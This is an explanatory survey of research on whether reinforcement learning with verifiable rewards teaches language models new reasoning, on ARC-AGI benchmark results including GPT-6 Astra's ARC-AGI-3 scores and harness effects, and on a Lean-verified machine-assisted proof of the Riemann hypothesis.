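RLVR rewards a model only for correct answers that the model itself has produced, so it might only make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current training does only this. They compared trained models with the same models before reinforcement learning (the base models) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

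### One attempt or many

The comparison uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n answers, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick k wrong ones. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 50%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

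Averages can hide a trade-off, as an invented example with two problems shows.

| Model | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% of the time | 2% of the time | 2% | about 99% |
| Trained | 60% of the time | never | 30% | about 50% |

The base model has only a 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, chance of failing all 256 attempts, and it overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, because a correct answer among 256 is of little use without a way to identify it. Yue and colleagues use a large k (the number of attempts) to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

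The model could lose its ability to solve problem B during training because the base model rarely solves it. If the algorithm samples eight answers per problem, as in Yue's training runs, all eight are wrong 85% of the time, leaving no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied. Yue and colleagues found that making the trained model choose its words more randomly restored this variety but recovered only part of the loss.

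Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 821 mathematics problems held back from training show a milder version of the pattern.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Models trained with five other algorithms had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of them slightly beat the base model. Pass@1 more than doubled with training, while pass@256 barely changed or fell. These results are therefore stronger evidence that training adds little to what a model can solve than that it narrows it. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

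### Right answers from wrong steps

With enough attempts, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. When a 32-billion-parameter base model was compared with a trained version, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Contamination cannot explain the 2025 result, because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much smaller on two easier benchmarks.

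Wen and colleagues had too many chains of thought to read by hand, so they used a small reasoning model to judge each one several times and checked some of its judgements on the hardest problems themselves. Such a judge may be biased towards chains written in the style of a reasoning model.

Yue and colleagues had already checked whether sound reasoning lay behind the base model's correct answers. Reading those answers, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 school problems it solved least often, and for 5 of the 6 hardest AIME problems. The base model also caught up in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests. Faulty reasoning probably inflates base models' scores on AIME, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

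Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning ends in the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the model's chains are sound, their average advantage (the reward relative to other answers to the same problem) is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the spread of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β and some chains are still unsound, so training makes sound chains more common. But if the model never produces a sound chain for a problem, there is none to reinforce. The theorem explains how good reasoning becomes more frequent, which Yue does not dispute, and leaves open whether training can create reasoning that was absent.

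### Problems the base model never solved

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new reasoning on the problems it never solves, but those problems give RLVR no signal. Longer training on more varied tasks might overcome this. The best-known attempt is ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL's developers acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

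Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using a programming language that no model could have seen before. They based it on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts every tape containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

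The model made no progress with ordinary RLVR because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This raised the reward at first, but the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs. When they went back to rewarding only fully correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, after the similar delayed jump in small networks learning modular addition.

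Judged by realistic numbers of attempts, this model learned something new. The base model failed 12,800 times in a row, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. That rate need not have been zero, and a defender of Yue's position could reply that the base model could already produce the solution, only very rarely. But Yue and colleagues note that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so their claim has to concern realistic numbers. The test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles, so the result does not show that the new skill is general.

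Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, trained a transformer from scratch on simple symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers also helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

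### Combining known skills

New reasoning might also consist of familiar steps combined in a new way. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, a model that knows both should be able to work out that g(f(cat)) is "ttaacc".

Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of them. The model learned to solve new combinations, including some longer than any it had trained on. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' models failing on new combinations of letter operations. But the researchers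 report in their summary that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that Yue's conclusion holds only for tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k.

Later experiments found stricter conditions. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already trained on worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had the individual skills. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports much the same result for chains of four string functions.

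| Training | All 21 functions | The 11 functions that keep the string's length |
|---|---|---|
| Worked combinations only | about 40% | 48% |
| Worked combinations, then reinforcement learning | about 50% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, with twice as many tokens | under 3% | under 3% |

The likely reason is again that the model produced too few correct answers to reward. If a model solves a four-part chain once in 10,000 attempts and the algorithm samples answers in groups of 16, 99.8% of the groups contain no correct answer. Yuan's model may have combined two functions correctly often enough for training to reinforce the skill, which would reconcile the results.

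Some combinations also remain harder than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Trained models coped with more numbers and with unseen arrangements of the calculation, but stayed weak on expressions nested towards the right, such as 50 − (8 ÷ (6 − 2)). A model with one general method for combining operations should perform more evenly across arrangements.

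### Harder, combined and novel problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three demands that ordinary mathematics benchmarks mix together.

| Demand | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | The same for a 12-sided figure |
| Combined | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
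| Novel strategy | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters |

A solver can split the last training problem into cases by how often "c" appears. For the test problem, it is much easier to count all 3^n strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems for each experiment. Gains on harder problems were often large but uneven. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles, while in geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. But for greatest common divisors, training on the first four levels of difficulty left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

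Training helped less with combining skills. Accuracy on one skill rose by nearly 70 points when the model practised it separately, but accuracy on problems that needed two skills together usually rose by about 6 points or not at all. On problems that needed a novel strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one case, the model had solved 70% of the unconventional matrix problems, but its accuracy fell by 30 points after it practised the conventional method.

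The failure to combine skills is what we would expect from Yuan's experiments, since the training rewarded each skill only by itself. The training also never rewarded the model for abandoning a familiar method. *OMEGA* is therefore strong evidence against expecting flexible reasoning from narrow practice, but weaker evidence about models trained on many subjects and strategies together. Still, new strategies again proved the hardest in *RL Grokking Recipe*, which shares several authors with *OMEGA*, although the ability to recombine skills improved more.

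### Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them with changed rules or altered images. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the changes, whereas those trained only by imitation tended to stick to the old rules. Imitation still helped as a first stage, because it made the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

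These were variants of the same tasks, a much smaller step than moving from mathematics to another subject. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained only on mathematics questions with whole-number answers showed no gain on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems. They attributed this to the mismatch in subject and answer format.

The difference between the two methods also depends on what the model imitates. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that imitating a stronger model's answers sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the long chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested. Imitation can evidently extend what a small model can do, but it requires a stronger model to imitate.

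*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of transfer from abstract training. The researchers collected worked solutions to three kinds of symbolic task: deduction (drawing conclusions from rules), induction (inferring a rule from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). Models trained on these solutions did better on realistic tasks written in ordinary language. The largest gain was 14.6 points, and typical gains were smaller. The result supports the idea that reasoning practice can transfer between subjects, but because the methods were fine-tuning and changes to the network's design, it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

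### Small experiments and frontier models

All these experiments used far less computing power than frontier laboratories do. Wen and colleagues note that high costs have kept most studies to models of at most 32 billion parameters. When they tried to reproduce one published training run, they used 32 processors for more than two weeks and reached about 44% on its main test, compared with the over 50% originally reported. The 2026 studies of skill composition are precise because they use small artificial tasks, so they don't test training at frontier scale either.

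Longer training could strengthen or weaken the case that reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning. The Manufactoria model made almost no visible progress for 450 steps before its breakthrough, and Yue's longest run in the table above stopped at 450. But pass@256 fell as that run continued. Frontier models have since produced proofs of open mathematical problems, but outsiders cannot sample their base models thousands of times to measure how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

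## Can models learn an unfamiliar task on the spot?

The model in the Manufactoria experiment needed hundreds of training steps to learn one new family of puzzles. People often work out an unfamiliar game within minutes, and the AI researcher François Chollet has argued that this kind of learning is the core of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knows about the tasks (its priors), the information it takes in while learning them (its experience) and the difficulty of generalising.

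By this definition, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. If two students start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain standard in chess after ten hours while the other needs a thousand, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Developers can likewise raise a model's skill with more training data, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are based on his definition. To compare people and machines fairly, the tasks avoid language and culture. They require only core knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist.

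*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. Even if that doubt is right, the benchmarks are useful because they test how well a system copes with new rules, whereas most of the tests described so far kept the rules fixed.

### From grid puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle has a different rule, which the test-taker has to infer from a few pairs of example inputs and outputs and then use to draw the output for a new input. In one kind of puzzle, each input shows several shapes and the output shows only the largest.

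ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored nearly 76% in a mode that limited its computing power and over 85% in a much more expensive one, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, attributes the breakthrough to reasoning during the test. LLMs that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

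ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules, and people take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for one in the first version. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain LLMs scored 0%. A month later, o3 scored about 3%, against a human average of 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power, reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle for a system that made many calls to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro by itself scored 54.2% at $15.72 a puzzle.

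ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few buttons, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In a game code-named cd82, one button turns a container, another dips or pours paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown at the top left. The player must discover all of this by trial and error. Later levels of each game combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

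### Counting actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the human baseline for level l is h actions and the model takes a, its score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets only 25% of the credit. Later levels count for more, so a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k, has the score

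$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels, and a model completes three levels in 20, 40 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%, for the game, although it finished 60% of the levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a model that scores below 1% may still have completed an occasional early level.

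ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing almost 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game once. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The original baseline was the second-best player's result, but one lucky early choice could distort the comparison, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

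ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But only 145 of the 342 published attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%, reached the end. All ten players finished the easiest game, and 2 of 14 finished the hardest. The median also leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it describes successful players rather than typical ones. The time limit was short, and some people may have succeeded with longer to play. Results on the older puzzles were similarly mixed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which crowd workers averaged 64% on a public set of ARC puzzles, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one worker.

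### How models failed below 1%

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of the models' recorded games in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It used AI tools to compare the models' written reasoning with a known strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure was identifying what a button did without working out how to use it to complete the game. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth action that one button turned the container, and two actions later that another button released paint. It never used the two buttons together to copy the pattern, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

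The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and spent their actions testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-4 similarly tends to give base-10 answers when asked to add in base 9, but in these games nobody had told the models the new rules.

Sometimes a model won a level for the wrong reason. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, on the false theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be won this way, but the next required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus to mention the right idea among many others, but less likely to settle on it and make a plan.

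*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on the benchmark, which models usually receive as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game in the same format when researchers supplied a suitable harness. Perception may still explain part of the low scores, but the replays also include several cases where a model saw a change correctly and drew the wrong conclusion.

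### GPT-6 Astra

Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. With a different harness, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and the cost of each run (to the nearest $100 in the table) for six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
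|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Standard harness keeps a plain-text record of what the model saw and what it replied. It deletes the model's reasoning after each turn and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The model can write notes in its replies to preserve what it has learned. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features for long conversations, which keep the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and replace old turns with a summary.

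Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. This may be because a model that loses its earlier conclusions has to work them out again, which takes more reasoning each time. That doesn't explain why Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. The effort settings also differ less than their names suggest, because a model with reasoning switched off can still reason in its visible replies.

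With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI even once models could finish the games.

The benchmark measures efficiency by counting actions, not cost or reasoning steps. A model can consider a thousand possible moves before it makes one. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize chose to count actions because they measure how much experience of the game the model needed, which is the part of Chollet's definition that earlier versions could not measure directly.

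As it played, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for an ordered series of changes to two mechanisms, which it named by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded which point on the grid to click for each operation, or the player's position and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified what the buttons did but couldn't turn this into rules they could plan with.

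Astra did much the same in code when a harness called PRO-LONG let it run programs. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. The people in the human study had no such tools, so this result reflects the model and its tools together.

### What the harness contributed

The 37-point gap between the two best scores could mean that Astra relies on outside help, or that the Standard harness removed something Astra needed. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested how deleting turns affects performance on a simple artificial task. A small model, gpt-6-luna, was given a fact early on and needed it later to choose among ten options. After the harness dropped the fact, the model chose correctly 200 times out of 200 if it could look the fact up again,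 but only 15 times if it could not, which is about as often as by guessing.

Lencevicius then tested which differences between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses affected scores, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The model scored 63 points higher with the Provider Adapter. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them recovered 86% of that gap when the harness also prompted the model to take notes. Without that prompt, summarising recovered 43%, and keeping the model's reasoning recovered the rest. These percentages are rough because he ran each configuration only once per game, and they may differ for Astra. They still suggest that much of the gap arises because the model no longer has information from earlier turns.

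On this evidence, the Provider Adapter score is the better estimate of how well Astra learns the games. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and few people would call that an unfair aid. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It now reports both scores.

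A harness containing strategies for the games raised Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses largely measure their designers' skill. Models can't yet reliably design harnesses themselves. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), frontier models built their own harness for ARC-AGI-3 and revised it twice. Scores ranged from zero to near-perfect, and even after a strong start, revisions did not reliably carry over to new games or preserve what already worked.

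### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet's definition requires a measure of intelligence to account for prior knowledge and experience, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice Astra had on games like these. ARC Prize believes that frontier models overfitted to the earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles are then new in detail but closely resemble ones from training. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

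A model does not need to be general to score well on unseen grid puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone in a few hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) measured the effect of practice more directly by giving a Qwen model a stream of ARC puzzles and then testing it on 100 new ones built from the same basic operations. Without any harness or training, the model solved 31. Harnesses that let it store lessons from earlier puzzles produced no measurable gain. After training that adjusted the model itself with an expert's guidance, it solved 47 to 52. Practice on related puzzles can therefore look like quick learning to someone who sees only the final test.

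ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. Its designers gave the private games different mechanics from the 25 public ones and rejected games that were too much like each other. But its paper warns that developers could train models on large numbers of similar synthetic games, and ARC Prize's post on Astra reports no check for this. Even with such practice, Astra still had to find the particular rules of each private game, so the result would keep some value. The comparison with people would be less fair, though, since none of them had trained on thousands of similar games. The scores alone can't show whether the sudden rise from 0.43% to 62.7% came from better learning, relevant practice or both.

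### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can solve a grid puzzle with a shortcut, like the network that distinguished stars from moons by their position. Suppose the largest shape happens to be blue in every example of the largest-shape puzzle. The rule "keep the blue shape" then fits all the examples, and it gives the correct answer whenever the largest shape in the test is also blue.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 score only the output, so they can miss such a shortcut. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends controlled variations, some that preserve the relevant structure and some that change it. In this example, a researcher could recolour the shapes, which should leave the answer unchanged, or enlarge a red one, which should change it.

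The successive levels of ARC-AGI-3 are a partial check of this kind. Opus's teleporting theory worked on the first level of ka59 but failed on the second. With the Provider Adapter, Astra completed nearly every level, usually in fewer actions than people. That would be hard to do with a seriously mistaken theory, but Astra could still have used rules that happen to work on a game's six to ten levels and would fail on further levels.

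### Small, closed worlds

The format of the games also limits what the result means. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing changes until the player acts, and every level has a definite way to win. This makes the rules easier to discover, because trying a button once is often enough to learn exactly what it does. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that systematically mapped the reachable situations in an early version of the games. It typically solved 30 of 52 levels without learning anything, far more than the LLMs of the time.

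Such a program would score poorly under the current rules if it needed many more actions than people, and Astra used too few actions to have won by trying everything on the screen. However, a household or an office has few fixed rules. An action may work one day and fail the next, its effects may take weeks to appear, and people may disagree about what counts as success. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn new rules quickly in a small, predictable world, but much weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar job.

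ARC Prize similarly described Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, though some commentators have called it that. The foundation pointed out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and matching people's efficiency on one type of game meets only part of that definition. ARC Prize accepts sponsorship from five AI labs, but an independent academic panel audits its testing.

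ARC Prize has not announced a successor to ARC-AGI-3, and its page on the series did not list one in early November 2026. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, co-founder Mike Knoop spoke of yearly releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* refers to an ARC-AGI-4 that would test open-ended innovation. ARC Prize says only that it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

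## What do machine proofs of open mathematical problems show?

An open problem in mathematics is a stricter test of novelty than a puzzle someone has designed, because there is no known solution to train a model on. Until recently, models were far from solving famous open problems. In spring 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, reported experts' marks for leading models' proofs on the six problems of that year's US olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the marks, and no other model reached 5%. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

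Scores on research-level problems rose later but just as steeply. On Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in September 2026. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. But the corrections alone can't explain the rise, since a strong solver would have scored far more than 5% even if half of the original problems had been faulty.

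FrontierMath checks only the final answer, but every step of a proof has to be valid. Experts can spend months checking a long proof, so mathematicians increasingly use software to do it.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. Other parts of Lean help search for proofs, as can an LLM. Lecture notes from MIT call this "untrusted search" because the kernel checks whatever it produces. A model can therefore make many wrong guesses without any of them getting into the finished proof.

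A user can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will treat the statement as proved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, explains that this lets people work out what would follow from an unproved conjecture. Users can also add their own axioms, including false ones. Anyone checking a proof therefore has Lean list the axioms the proof depends on. The list should contain at most three standard axioms, and it also shows any use of "sorry".

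Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people have in mind. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that anyone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, although it is a different claim. It is also easy to write the wrong statement by accident. If a user declares the numbers in a formula as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, and a theorem that looks right may have an unintended meaning. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics therefore has to check the statement. This is much less work than reading the proof, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already includes maintainer-checked statements of some famous conjectures.

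### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many, so proving the hypothesis would take a general argument.

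On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released a Lean library of about 17 million lines instead of a written proof.

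The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks, each ruling out a different kind of error.

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement is not the real Riemann Hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The library is broken or incomplete | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
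| The library proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| A faulty checker accepts an invalid proof | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The statement of the theorem could also contain a mistake, but it was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody had tailored it to fit the proof.

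Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the library's five main theorems use only the three standard axioms, as unwire.hk (2026) reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證*. The theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how the primes are divided among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... There is now very little doubt that these theorems are true.

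### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof extends a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method relies on a basic fact about polynomials. A polynomial has a zero of order M at a point a if it is divisible by (x − a)^M. If a polynomial of degree D has a zero of order at least M at each of N points, then

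$$N \le \frac{D}{M}$$

Stepanov showed that there are few points of a given kind by constructing a low-degree polynomial with a high-order zero at each of them. The method does not carry over directly to Riemann's original problem, because it uses derivatives to find the order of a zero and whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense.

In a note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real one. He replaced derivatives with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge says this was one of tens of such contributions, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert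 in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

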